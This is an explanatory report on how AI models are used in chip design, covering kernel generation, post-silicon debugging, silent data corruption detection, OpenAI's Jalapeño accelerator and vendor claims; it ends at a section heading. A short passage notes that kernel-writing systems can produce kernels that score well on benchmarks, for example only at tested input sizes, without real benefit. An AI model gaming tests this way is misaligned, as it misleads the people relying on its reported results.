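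AI models are much worse at writing code for some processors than for others. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, given a few examples and four attempts, wrote correct kernels for 92% of tasks in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language, but only 14% in Ascend C, which is for Huawei's accelerators. *CodegenBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with nine models on three processors. The models did worst on Sunway, a Chinese design with the least public documentation and example code of the three.

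*Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining* (2026) concludes that models rely on memorised patterns and don't really learn to program new hardware. Meta's results count against the strong form of this claim, since MTIA's details were also missing from the models' training data and KernelEvolve supplied them as notes. But Meta made the task easier by using Triton for most of its kernels. Triton also works on NVIDIA and AMD chips and has plenty of public examples, though someone first had to build a compiler to translate it for MTIA. A company whose new chip has only its own low-level language starts much closer to the 14%.

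Early chips are also scarce, and many engineers want to use them. The system in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* therefore runs lightweight checks on each new design before trying it on the device for the first time, and it stops slow variants early.

Speed scores need checking as well. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that systems can produce kernels that score well on a benchmark without helping in real use. A kernel might be fast only for the input sizes in the test. Meta's gains on whole models are harder to fake, but only Meta can measure them.

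## Finding faults in manufactured chips

A board can boot with a faulty chip on it, so engineers keep testing new chips for months after bring-up. Real chips run far more cycles than simulations do, so they expose rarer faults. Simulating physical faults also takes a lot of computing time. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports using over three million simulator hours to inject faults into a gate-level model of one GPU, with only small test programs.

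On a real chip, engineers can read only the signals that its designers connected to recording circuits before manufacture. The same program may also fail on one run and pass on the next. A failure can depend on the voltage, the temperature or a flaw in one particular chip, and an RTL simulation includes none of these.

### From a wrong result to its cause

Suppose every check missed the late "full" signal in the eight-slot queue, and the accelerator was manufactured with the fault. It gives a wrong answer about once an hour while running a language model.

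Engineers have to reproduce the failure often enough to study it. If it occurs at random once an hour on average, a chip that still has the fault will pass a one-hour test 37% of the time (e^−1) and a three-hour test 5% of the time (e^−3). Every experiment therefore takes hours until someone finds a program that triggers the failure every few seconds.

To find a fault, engineers change one condition at a time, such as the program, its inputs, the clock speed, the voltage, the temperature, or the chip itself. In this example, making the matrix unit pause more often fills the queue and raises the failure rate. The cause may lie outside the chip. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026), a case study of an encryption accelerator that apparently ran on an FPGA, warns that a symptom at the boundary between host computer and accelerator doesn't show which side caused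 it. It recommends varying the host's settings before searching the RTL.

The engineers then capture a trace using a trace buffer, a small memory on the chip that stores a few chosen signals every cycle. A buffer with 1,024 entries covers about a microsecond at one gigahertz, so they set a trigger to stop recording when something suspicious happens, such as a write to a queue with eight occupied slots.

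The trace may show what went wrong without showing why. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, distinguish bugs in the design, which affect most or all chips in a batch, from manufacturing defects, which differ from chip to chip. Design bugs can be logical or electrical:

| | Logic bug | Electrical bug | Manufacturing defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A "full" signal that arrives a cycle late | Noise on the power supply that flips a bit | A flawed wire in one chip |
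| Chips that fail | Most or all | Most or all, at certain voltages, speeds or temperatures | One or a few |
| Usual effect of a slower clock | None | The failure often disappears | Varies |
| Usual remedy | Firmware workaround or respin | New voltage or clock settings, or respin | Discard the chip and improve the production tests |

These signs can be misleading. The queue's bug is purely logical, but slowing only the memory controller would make the failure disappear, because the queue would stop filling. An electrical bug may at first show up only on the few slowest chips and look like a manufacturing defect.

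Firmware can work around the queue fault by setting the limit to seven. If no workaround exists, the company needs a respin, which sometimes requires new masks for the metal layers only. *Chat Debugging* (Hu and Ash, 2026) points out that a company that rushes into a respin without understanding the cause may soon need another.

### How little chip companies publish

Machine learning could help with each of these steps, but the public evidence is limited. Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) write in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* that "little research literature exists" on using AI effectively for post-silicon validation and debugging. The workshop took place in December 2024, so the report misses the latest work. Even so, most of the results below come from universities and data-centre operators rather than from the laboratories where companies debug new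 chips.

Chip makers use these methods. Intel (2023) said it applied machine learning before and after manufacture to make the best use of limited test time and to direct tests towards hard-to-evaluate parts of its Xeon processors. The statement doesn't include the number of bugs found or days saved this way.

Companies have good reasons not to publish, since failure logs expose weaknesses in products they haven't yet sold. The lack of publications is therefore poor evidence that they make little use of AI. Without publications, though, outsiders can't estimate how much time AI has saved at this stage, which could be a lot or none.

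### Choosing which signals to record

Designers have to guess before manufacture which signals engineers will want to see afterwards. *A Post-Silicon Trace Analysis Approach for System-on-Chip Protocol Debug* (2020) describes the usual practice, in which designers connect a few thousand of the chip's signals to the recording circuits. During debugging, engineers route a small subset of these to the chip's pins. If the designers left out the queue's "full" signal, adding it requires a respin.

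Older selection methods worked at the level of individual gates. *A Communication-Centric Observability Selection for Post-Silicon System-on-Chip Integration Debug* (2019) describes a method that instead chooses which messages between blocks to record, so that they cover as many of the chip's transactions as possible. For the queue, this would mean recording "number sent" and "number received" rather than the internal pointers. The paper leaves tests on more complex chips to future work.

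Neither of these methods depends on machine learning, which is used later to analyze the recorded traces. *Feature Engineering for Scalable Application-Level Post-Silicon Debugging* (2021) describes models trained on recorded messages to separate correct runs from buggy ones. This can work because a bug typically appears as an unusual pattern of consecutive messages, such as nine numbers sent to the queue before any come out. The models save engineers from searching for such patterns by eye, but only if the designers chose to record the relevant messages.

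### Grouping failures and matching them to known bugs

A night of tests on dozens of boards can produce hundreds of failures from a handful of causes. Grouping software describes each failure by features such as the test, the error code, the voltage and the last few messages, then puts similar failures together so that an engineer can investigate one from each group. The idea is more than a decade old. *A Multi-stage Error Diagnosis for APB Transaction* (2025) cites work from 2013 on detecting anomalies in manufactured chips and from 2014 on clustering failures in RTL tests.

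Language models can also compare a new log with old bug reports, even when different engineers described the same problem in different words. The nearest industrial trial involved network equipment rather than chips. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) gave agents the logs and test data from failures in nightly tests at Westermo, a Swedish manufacturer. The agents wrote reports on the likely cause, and six practitioners assessed the reports. Over 120 runs, a single agent was faster and cheaper than a team of agents. But the runs repeated only two real failures, far too few to show how often such a report would be right.

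Logs are a weak guide to hardware faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) studied 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters that sometimes computed wrong results. One GPU miscalculated buffer sizes, and the program later stopped at a correct line of code and reported mismatched array shapes. A model that matched this log to known bugs would probably classify the failure as a software error. ByteDance's engineers often made the same mistake and spent days or weeks looking for bugs that didn't exist.

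### Writing programs that stress a chip

Many complex chips go through a system-level test, in which they run ordinary software on a board like the one in the final product. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)* (Xu, Schwachhofer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phone chip, which has to boot Android, take a call and stream a video. Some defects appear only when the chip is hot or drawing a lot of power, so the test programs should create those conditions. Engineers assemble these programs by hand, often without knowing the chip's internal structure.

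In *Large Language Models to Generate System-Level Test Programs Targeting Non-functional Properties* (2024), Schwachhofer, Domanski and colleagues made an early attempt to automate the writing of system-level test programs. They asked the open model Code Llama for C programs that would complete as many instructions per cycle as possible, since a busy processor gets hotter. About four in five of the 5,000 programs compiled and ran in simulation. The best one matched the result of genetic programming, a search that repeatedly mutates and recombines its best programs.

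In the 2025 experiment, Xu and colleagues measured the real power consumption of the processor running on an FPGA. The language model received a few earlier programs with their power readings, outlined a new program in pseudocode and then wrote it in C. The system ran each program, scored it zero if it failed, and kept the better ones as examples for later prompts.

After 24 hours and 2,021 programs, the language model's best program drew 5.042 watts. Genetic programming reached 5.682 watts in 39 hours, about 13% more. In earlier experiments the language model had rarely improved much after its first day, so the extra 15 hours don't make the comparison unfair.

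The language model's programs do have the advantage of looking more like software that a customer might run. But both experiments measured activity rather than defects found, and neither used a manufactured version of the chip. Code Llama dates from 2023, so a current model might well beat the genetic search.

### Shortening production tests

Every chip also goes through shorter tests at the factory. Scan tests load patterns into the chip's registers and check how the logic responds, while functional tests run programs on it. Time on the test equipment is expensive, so a factory can't test each chip for long.

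A learned model can adapt the tests to each chip. It uses early measurements, such as speed and leakage current, to predict whether the chip would pass a later test. The factory then skips that test for the chips most likely to pass. Suppose 1,000 of a million chips would fail the later test, and the model clears 800,000 chips, including 20 of the bad ones. The factory saves 80% of the time spent on that test, but ships 20 defective chips that the test would have caught. *Experts in the Loop* (2022) deals with the related problem of identifying which of many measured variables matter, using a neural network and expert advice.

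Chen and colleagues write that research on learning from production tests has mainly aimed to cut costs. They also report that defective chips reach data centres at least ten times as often as industry targets allow. Using the time saved in testing to run better tests may therefore be worth more than cutting costs.

### Chips that compute wrongly without warning

Some of these defective chips return wrong results without an error message, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. According to Vavelidou and colleagues, data-centre operators find it in roughly one device per thousand. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators would contain about ten affected devices.

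*ITHICA*, a tool from Stanford and Google, adds checks to ordinary programs, mainly by running an instruction twice and comparing the answers. This can catch even a permanent fault, because the faults that escape factory tests tend to depend on what the chip was doing just before, so they may not affect both answers equally. To show this, the team simulated a CVA6 processor with the "operand ready" signal stuck on. The first of two identical multiplications used its operand too early and read a zero, while the second read the correct number.

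The team tested the tool on more than 3,000 servers that Google suspected or knew to be defective. Its checks caught 39% more faulty servers than the checks already built into the same programs. Only one of the defective servers the team analysed failed in tests of a single instruction. The others failed only on longer sequences of instructions, and some only on whole programs.

Meta (2022) reported that short tests run alongside normal work found 70% of the corruptions in its data centres within 15 days. Opportunistic tests, which run when a machine is out of service, could take about six months to find the same corruptions, but only they found the remaining 30%. Chips can also become faulty later. Of the faults Zheng and colleagues studied in ByteDance's clusters, 25% appeared before deployment and 40% only after about a year.

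Standard stress tests missed over 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs, often because a fault appeared only with particular calculations or input values. On two GPUs, detailed recording made the fault harder to catch by lowering the error rate, apparently because it changed the timing. ByteDance's system therefore replays the same training steps on two groups of GPUs, whose results should match bit for bit, and then searches for the faulty device in the group that differs. The system has handled 40 incidents. Zheng and colleagues report that it cut diagnosis from days to under an hour, but also that comparing the groups can take hours.

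A second ByteDance system, Aegis, checks calculations during training. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, base part of it on a property of matrix multiplication:

(A × B) × **1** = A × (B × **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so multiplying by it adds up each row. Take a row of A that holds 1 and 2, and a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product is (19, 22), which adds up to 41. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 is also 41. If a faulty GPU returns 23 instead of 22, the sums no longer agree. Rounding also causes small mismatches, so Aegis repeats suspicious calculations while the GPU would otherwise be idle and compares the results exactly.

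Over 35 million GPU-hours, Aegis found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible training failure. In a separate trial on eight faulty machines, Aegis detected all eight and the vendor's diagnostics detected two, but the comparison favours Aegis because all eight machines had already passed offline stress tests. On one GPU, the team traced the errors to the matrix hardware of a single execution unit. The same inputs gave correct results on that unit's vector hardware.

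These are the strongest published results in this area, and they come from compilers, replay and checksums rather than machine learning. Chen and colleagues suggest that a learned model could spot defective machines from system-level signals. The simplest version of this idea looks unpromising, because error counters, clock speeds and temperatures in ByteDance's data looked the same on defective GPUs as on healthy ones. A model would probably have to examine the computed results, as the checksums already do. An agent might be more useful for writing the extra checks that each new kind of calculation needs.

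### Students debugging circuits with language models

Two August 2026 studies from Oklahoma State University examined how people use language models to diagnose faulty physical circuits. Hu and Ash collected 17 chat logs from a 2025 laboratory exam in which third-year students had 30 minutes to find a planted fault. The models' answers reflected a good deal of knowledge about circuits. In one log, ChatGPT listed four possible causes of an amplifier's failure, and the fourth, missing bias resistors, was correct, but the student kept suspecting the connections and ran out of time.

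Almost all the factual errors came after a student uploaded a photograph. In one picture, a clip lay across the positive rail but connected to the negative one, and ChatGPT 5.1 reported the wrong connection. Another student's correctly wired amplifier seemed not to amplify because the oscilloscope's probe setting was wrong. A 10× probe passes on a tenth of the voltage, so an oscilloscope set for a 1× probe shows a tenth of the true value. Given a photograph, ChatGPT responded that it was "99% confident" the student had used the wrong pins. After a second photograph, it made three more claims about the wiring, all false.

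In *WIP*, Ash and Hu (2026) followed one fourth-year student who used GPT-4o. Software errors usually took one prompt to fix, while hardware problems took several rounds of suggestions and measurements. The model also lost track of the circuit in long conversations, so the student had to restate what was connected. One session ended without a solution after ten prompts and an hour, because the student had no spare cable or second computer to isolate the fault.

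Neither study can supply an error rate for a chip laboratory. The exam study had 17 logs from students who chose to use a model, and it did not measure whether the models improved their results. The models are also old, and newer ones may read photographs much better. Chip engineers work mainly from instrument readings, and the faults they look for are inside the silicon, so a photograph of the board would not show them.

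The probe case is still relevant because ChatGPT could have read the wiring perfectly but gone wrong by trusting the oscilloscope. In a chip laboratory, readings can mislead in many more ways. For example, the voltage at the power supply may differ from the voltage at the chip. An agent that doesn't question its readings could blame the design for a measurement error. If the company believed the agent, it might pay for an unnecessary respin.

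## What companies report from real chip projects

Benchmarks measure how well agents do on individual tasks. A company that builds a whole chip can see whether the project finished sooner, but it chooses which dates and figures to publish.

OpenAI has published more about its first accelerator, Jalapeño, than most companies have about their chips. Jalapeño runs trained models but isn't meant for training them. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which the company believes is a record for an advanced chip of this type. It credits its own models with speeding up "parts of the design and optimization process".

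### How long Jalapeño took

The nine months cover only the period from the first RTL to tape-out, according to ServeTheHome's (2026) coverage of OpenAI's talk at the Hot Chips conference. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025. The two figures are consistent if OpenAI started writing RTL around February 2025, after about seven months of hiring, architecture and specification.

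Both counts stop at tape-out, before any chip exists, but a deployment plan was already public by then. In October 2025, Cherney and Bajwa reported in *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor* (2025) that OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom would deploy 10 gigawatts of custom chips, starting in the second half of 2026.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and design work begin | Shan and colleagues |
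| About February 2025 | First RTL | Nine months before tape-out |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | Shan and colleagues |
| About May 2026 | First chips reach the laboratory | Three months of bring-up by late August |
| June 2026 | Samples run AI models at the intended speed and power | OpenAI |
| August 2026 | First benchmark results; B0 stepping in manufacture | Shan and colleagues |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment | OpenAI |
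| 2027 | Production rises gradually, with most output late in the year | Shan and colleagues |

The summary at the top of OpenAI's June announcement has the nine months ending at "production", but the main text has them ending at tape-out. Only tape-out fits the other dates.

Tom's Hardware puts the usual time to design such a chip from scratch at one and a half to two years. Nine months would be 50% to 63% shorter, and 16 months would be 11% to 33% shorter. "From scratch" suggests that the usual figure includes architecture but perhaps not hiring, so the true saving is probably in between.

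The project as a whole looks much less unusual. It will have taken almost three and a half years from the first hiring to the bulk of production, and the record nine months are less than a quarter of that. NVIDIA's Rubin accelerator taped out in October 2025, one month before Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues report that by August 2026, Rubin systems were starting to ship to customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples.

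The most recent deployment report, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips*, describes talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre that OpenAI would lease from SB Energy, a company majority-owned by SoftBank. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*, places the site near Austin, Texas, and notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. A pair of racks with 128 Jalapeño chips draws roughly 160 kilowatts, so 300 megawatts could run up to 240,000 chips, or fewer after allowing for cooling. The 300 megawatts would be 3% of the 10 gigawatts planned.

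### Smaller arithmetic circuits

OpenAI's most specific claims about AI's part in the design concern the circuits that add and multiply. In August, the company told SemiAnalysis that AI assistance had reduced the vector unit's area by 8% and the matrix engine's by 10%. It published a technical report on November 18. *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the report's figures as about 13% for the vector unit and 10% for the matrix unit.

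The two vector figures may measure different things. The November figure covers only standard cells, the small ready-made gates that make up a chip's logic, but a vector unit also contains memory. If standard cells filled about 60% of the unit, cutting their area by 13% would shrink the whole unit by about 8%. OpenAI may also have revised its estimate.

One change made a multiplier's standard cells about 15% smaller and let it finish in one clock cycle instead of two. Designers can then remove the registers that a two-cycle multiplier normally needs to hold the half-finished result. Another change made an adder about 15% smaller at the same speed.

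According to 凤凰网, tests on the manufactured chip confirmed these improvements. Such tests can show that the new circuits work, but they can't directly measure how much area the circuits saved, because that requires a comparison with an earlier version of the design that presumably was never manufactured. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI reported better timing and power for these blocks without specifying the voltage and temperature conditions.

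The savings also apply only to parts of the chip. If, for example, the matrix engines take up 30% of the chip and the vector units 10%, cutting them by 10% and 13% respectively would free about 4% of the chip. That is a useful gain because OpenAI plans to make the chip in large numbers.

A smaller circuit doesn't by itself lead to an earlier tape-out. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes the benefit as fitting more computing performance into the chip "on schedule". AI saved time in finding the improvements. Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said human designers would have needed weeks to identify some of them.

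### Little detail on verification

Verification takes about half of a typical project, so it offers more room to save time than arithmetic circuits do. In its August article, OpenAI credits AI with shortening the "design, measurement, and verification loops". Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* quotes Richard Ho, the head of OpenAI's hardware programme, on using "hundreds" of agents for verification, area optimisation and timing closure (making every signal arrive within its clock cycle).

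Neither the June announcement nor the August article gives the hours saved, the number of bugs the agents found or the share of tests they wrote. The dates suggest that AI played a limited role. OpenAI began the work in early 2025 with GPT-4o. When Lowe and colleagues later used the same model to write tests, those tests exercised only about half the code of their two largest designs, which were tiny compared with an accelerator. OpenAI's models improved during 2025, but the agents that led the benchmarks in late 2026 came after tape-out. OpenAI credits its earlier models with helping to design and bring up the chip, and its latest models with programming it.

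### Kernels and bring-up

The evidence for AI's contribution is stronger for work done after the chips arrived. Shan and colleagues describe kernels of up to about 3,000 lines, with automatic checks for correctness. People worked closely with the model on the early kernels. Later, a scaled-up internal version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did more of the work alone. When SemiAnalysis wanted to test the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, OpenAI had no kernels for the type of attention that model uses, so Codex wrote them without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers.

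OpenAI reports that Codex helped bring three open-weight models, which anyone can download, to high performance within two months, though none was in the original production plan. For selected blocks of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. Expert code is a more demanding baseline than the standard PyTorch versions that Meta used for KernelEvolve. But OpenAI selected the blocks, and it doesn't say in its article how long the experts spent on their versions.

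OpenAI also made the task easier for its models. It designed the chip to behave predictably, so software can plan where data goes and when. Its kernel language, Gluon, builds on Triton, which also helped Meta's models. A simulator predicts the chip's performance to within 5%, so an agent can test many ideas without waiting for a scarce sample chip.

The result was a working system after only three months with real chips. At peak throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the NVIDIA systems in OpenAI's comparison. The advantage comes from low power. Multiplying OpenAI's figures by each chip's power rating gives Jalapeño 11% more output per chip package on one model, but 17% and 23% less on the other two. (Its rating is 700 watts, and NVIDIA's packages are rated at 1,200 or 1,400.)

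SemiAnalysis watched benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the tests left out the long, multi-step conversations that agents produce. Shan and colleagues consider Rubin a fairer comparison than the older NVIDIA systems. By their figures, Jalapeño beats Rubin's July results on output per megawatt and roughly matches them on output per dollar. They infer from the lack of independent Rubin benchmarks that NVIDIA's software was still immature, though NVIDIA may have had other reasons for not sharing results.

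The benchmarks ran on the first stepping, A0. Its successor, B0, should do about 25% more work per watt, and engineers will be able to record much more of what happens inside it. The added recording suggests that the A0 team had the usual problem of signals that nobody had connected to the recording circuits. SemiAnalysis doesn't report whether B0 also corrects bugs. If OpenAI needs B0 for production, Jalapeño will be one of the many chips that missed first-silicon success.

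### Other reasons the project was fast

Shan and colleagues take the timeline as proof that AI is accelerating chip design. But they point out that OpenAI spent heavily, hired an excellent team and made pragmatic choices, and any of these could have shortened the project.

Broadcom's help may have mattered most. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed its knowledge of connectivity and other areas. Broadcom also turned the design into silicon, and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, worked on the boards and racks. Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom reuses much of its own logic across its custom chips, which lets it deliver new ones faster than other companies. Siemens found the same pattern in its survey, where projects that assemble already verified blocks spend the least time on verification.

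OpenAI also had no earlier chip to stay compatible with, whereas NVIDIA has to keep old software running on each new GPU. OpenAI could therefore leave out anything its models don't need. Jalapeño has one large computing die, a simplified internal network and a separate small die for its fast external links. A simpler chip has fewer interactions between blocks to verify.

Without a similar project that did not use AI, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the saving came from each of these causes. The published details suggest that AI helped modestly before tape-out and more in writing kernels afterwards. OpenAI's second-generation chip, which it described in August as "deep in development", will be a better test because much stronger models are available from the start, although some of any improvement will come from the team's experience with the first chip.

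### AMD's processor blocks

OpenAI has since applied its models to AMD's chips. According to 凤凰网, the models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU, which engineers had already heavily optimised. The best result was a 14% improvement in power, performance and area, the three measures that designers trade off against one another. Blocks for AMD's next flagship CPU improved by single-digit percentages.

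The baseline is better here than in most company claims because AMD's engineers had a finished design to compare with. AMD also has a commercial reason to reject changes that don't help. It used some of the changes in a chip it recently sent for manufacture, and others are in its production design files for later versions.

This kind of task suits AI well because the original block defines what the new one must do, so a formal verification tool can check that the two behave identically. The agent doesn't have to interpret an ambiguous specification, which was the main weakness of AI-written testbenches.

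The 14% reduction is a maximum for certain blocks. If a block fills 5% of a GPU, making it 14% smaller shrinks the whole chip by 0.7%. OpenAI also says the gains equal about a year of normal design progress and took less than five months. That would be at least 2.4 times the usual pace for this one task, but the year is an estimate of what AMD's engineers would have done otherwise.

### What Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens sell

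Most chip companies will get agents from their existing EDA suppliers. Cadence, one of these suppliers, launched its ChipStack AI Super Agent in February 2026. The agent writes design code, testbenches and test plans, reruns tests and debugs failures. Cadence claims up to ten times the productivity on these tasks and names Altera, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and Tenstorrent as early users.

A reported productivity gain depends on what the company counts. Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to write a testbench, and an agent writes one in an hour, which is ten times as fast. If the engineer then spends three hours reviewing and correcting it, the overall work goes only two and a half times as fast. If the testbench misses a bug that a person would have caught, the company may lose all the time it saved. A customer's figure for hours per verified block, including review, would be more informative than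 the maximum speedup a vendor reports.

Cadence also uses the term "Level 5" autonomy, which comes from self-driving cars and means that a car can drive anywhere without a person. Chip design has no equivalent test, but a strict definition would require an agent to take any specification to tape-out with nobody reviewing its work. The best agent tested on DVBench completed about a fifth of the benchmark's verification tasks, so general-purpose agents, at least, are far from that standard.

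Synopsys claims that its AgentEngineer agents produce validated RTL up to 50 times faster. How much that means depends on what counts as "validated", because a design can pass its tests and still be wrong. In the ChipArc study, about 7% of the designs that passed the official tests were wrong, and those designs were small. A 50-fold speedup is plausible for a first version of a simple block that passes its tests, since a model can write one in minutes. It would be extraordinary for a new matrix unit checked well enough to manufacture.

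In October 2026, Synopsys and OpenAI announced a joint product, GPT-Synopsys. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) describes it as a specialised model that will operate EDA tools. The partnership gives OpenAI a commercial interest in AI appearing to have worked well on Jalapeño.

Siemens sells AI features for verification and also runs the industry's main survey of verification. The survey's poor results for 2026 show that large gains had not yet reached the industry as a whole. They don't show that the new tools fail, because many of the projects began before agents were on sale. The 2028 edition should be more informative.

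### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

Google has the longest record of using AI on its own accelerators, and its best-known method, AlphaChip, led to a dispute that is still unresolved. AlphaChip places macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories, during physical layout. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2021, in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design*. A neural network puts the macros on the chip one at a time and receives a reward at the end:

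reward = −(wire length) − λ × (congestion) − γ × (density)

The weights λ and γ set how strongly the network avoids crowded wiring and crowded cells. Training on earlier blocks should help it place the macros in a new block faster and better. The paper reported that the network took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts.

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method. In their tests, it often did worse than both a commercial tool and simulated annealing, an older search method that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Igor Markov, then at Synopsys, argued in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024 that the original paper had left out essential data and compared its method with weak alternatives.

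In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean objected that Cheng's team had not first trained the network on earlier blocks, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too early. Cheng's team had already responded to the first point by noting that Google had not released the TPU blocks it used for this earlier training. *Nature* reviewed Google's original paper and published an addendum in September 2024 without retracting the paper.

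Google reports that it kept using AlphaChip, which placed macros in 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of the next generation, Trillium. Average wire length was 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in layouts by Google's engineers. Use across three generations is good evidence that the layouts were fit to manufacture. It doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best commercial tools, which was the critics' main question, and shorter wires in some blocks don't show whether any TPU arrived sooner.

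AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to rewrite a program and builds on the versions that score best, much as Meta's KernelEvolve does. It removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, and the TPU's designers confirmed that the new version was correct. Google reports that the ordinary synthesis software also found this saving later in the design flow, so the TPU would have had it without AlphaEvolve.

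Google's larger gain, like OpenAI's, was in software. AlphaEvolve sped up an important matrix-multiplication kernel by an average of 23%, but because the kernel is only one component of training, this cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by only 1%.

### What a convincing report would contain

A company that wanted to show that AI had shortened a chip project would start by publishing the dates of every stage, from the first specification to delivery in volume. It would publish the same dates for a comparable earlier chip and state how much of each design it had reused. For Jalapeño, this would clear up most of the confusion over the nine-month and 16-month figures.

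A useful company report would also count people's time, including the hours spent preparing specifications for the agents, reviewing their output and cleaning up after failed attempts. Quilter's figure of 38.5 hours for laying out a computer's boards looks less impressive once the preparation it left out is included. The report would also give the models' names and dates, because a two-year project will use several generations of them.

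Faster work is of little use if quality drops, so the report would list the bugs that engineers found after the agents had finished, separating those found before tape-out from those found on silicon. It would also show whether the company made a new stepping to fix a fault or only to improve the chip. For circuit improvements, it would compare the old and new versions at the same clock speed, voltage and temperature, and give the saving for the whole chip as well as for the block with the largest saving.

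The best evidence would come from an experiment inside one project. An accelerator has dozens of blocks, so a company could pair blocks of similar size and difficulty and randomly choose one from each pair for its engineers to develop with agents. Funding, outside partners and the team's experience would be nearly the same for both groups. The company could then publish the ratio between the two groups' hours per verified block, and the number of late bugs in each group, without revealing anything about the chip's design.

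## How a faster task changes the delivery date

When verification gets faster, how much sooner the chip arrives depends on how much of the schedule verification took up and on what the company does with the time it saves. Cadence advertises up to ten times the productivity in verification, but even a gain that large won't cut the whole schedule to a tenth.

### The limit on total speedup

Suppose a project takes time T, and AI makes a share p of that time go s times as fast. The accelerated part used to take pT and now takes pT/s, while the rest still takes (1 − p)T. The total speedup, S, is the old time divided by the new time:

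S = T ÷ ((1 − p)T + pT/s) = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl proposed for parallel computers in 1967 and which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to AI-assisted work. However large s becomes, S can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p). If p is one half, even AI that finishes its share of the work instantly can only double the overall speed.

In the illustrative schedule below, an accelerator takes 18 months to reach tape-out, and verification takes 60% of that time. For simplicity, each stage starts only when the one before it has finished.

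| Stage | Months now | Verification ten times faster | Instant verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 10.8 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Other work before tape-out | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Manufacture and packaging | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bring-up | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Production ramp | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 36 | 26.3 | 25.2 |
| Speedup | | 1.37 | 1.43 |

Verification takes 10.8 of 36 months, so its share of the schedule, p, is 0.3. Doubling the speed of verification saves 5.4 months, which is half of the possible gain. Going from ten times faster to instant saves only about one more month.

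The result also depends on the milestone used as the end point. Up to tape-out, p is 0.6, and the tenfold speedup cuts the schedule from 18 months to 8.3, an overall speedup of 2.17 times. A company that measures only to tape-out, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño's nine months, will therefore report a larger speedup than one that measures to volume production.

AI can speed up several stages at once. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, extends the formula to cover this:

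S = 1 ÷ (h + w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …)

Each w is a stage's share of the original schedule, each s is that stage's speedup, and h is the time added by managing and checking the new way of working. In the central scenario, for roughly 2027–2031, specification and RTL go four times as fast, verification twice as fast, and the later stages 1.03 to 1.25 times as fast. A chip then reaches the end of its qualification tests 1.47 times as fast, compared with 1.16 in the cautious scenario and 2.0 in the optimistic one. Wang made up the inputs to show how the formula behaves, so the results are not forecasts. They also leave out the production ramp.

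Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, considers a cut to one-third of today's development time credible, because design problems that used to take weeks or even three months to fix now often take days. A threefold speedup requires p, the share of the schedule being sped up, to be at least two-thirds. In the worked schedule, bring-up and all the work before tape-out take 22 of 36 months, or 61%, so even doing all of it instantly would give only a 2.6-fold speedup.

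Chen may not be counting the production ramp. Without the ramp, the schedule is 27 months and the target is nine. Manufacturing takes five months in both cases, which leaves four months for work that now takes 22. All of that work would have to go five and a half times as fast, and quicker repairs of individual problems are weak evidence that it could.

### Why engineer-hours give the wrong answer

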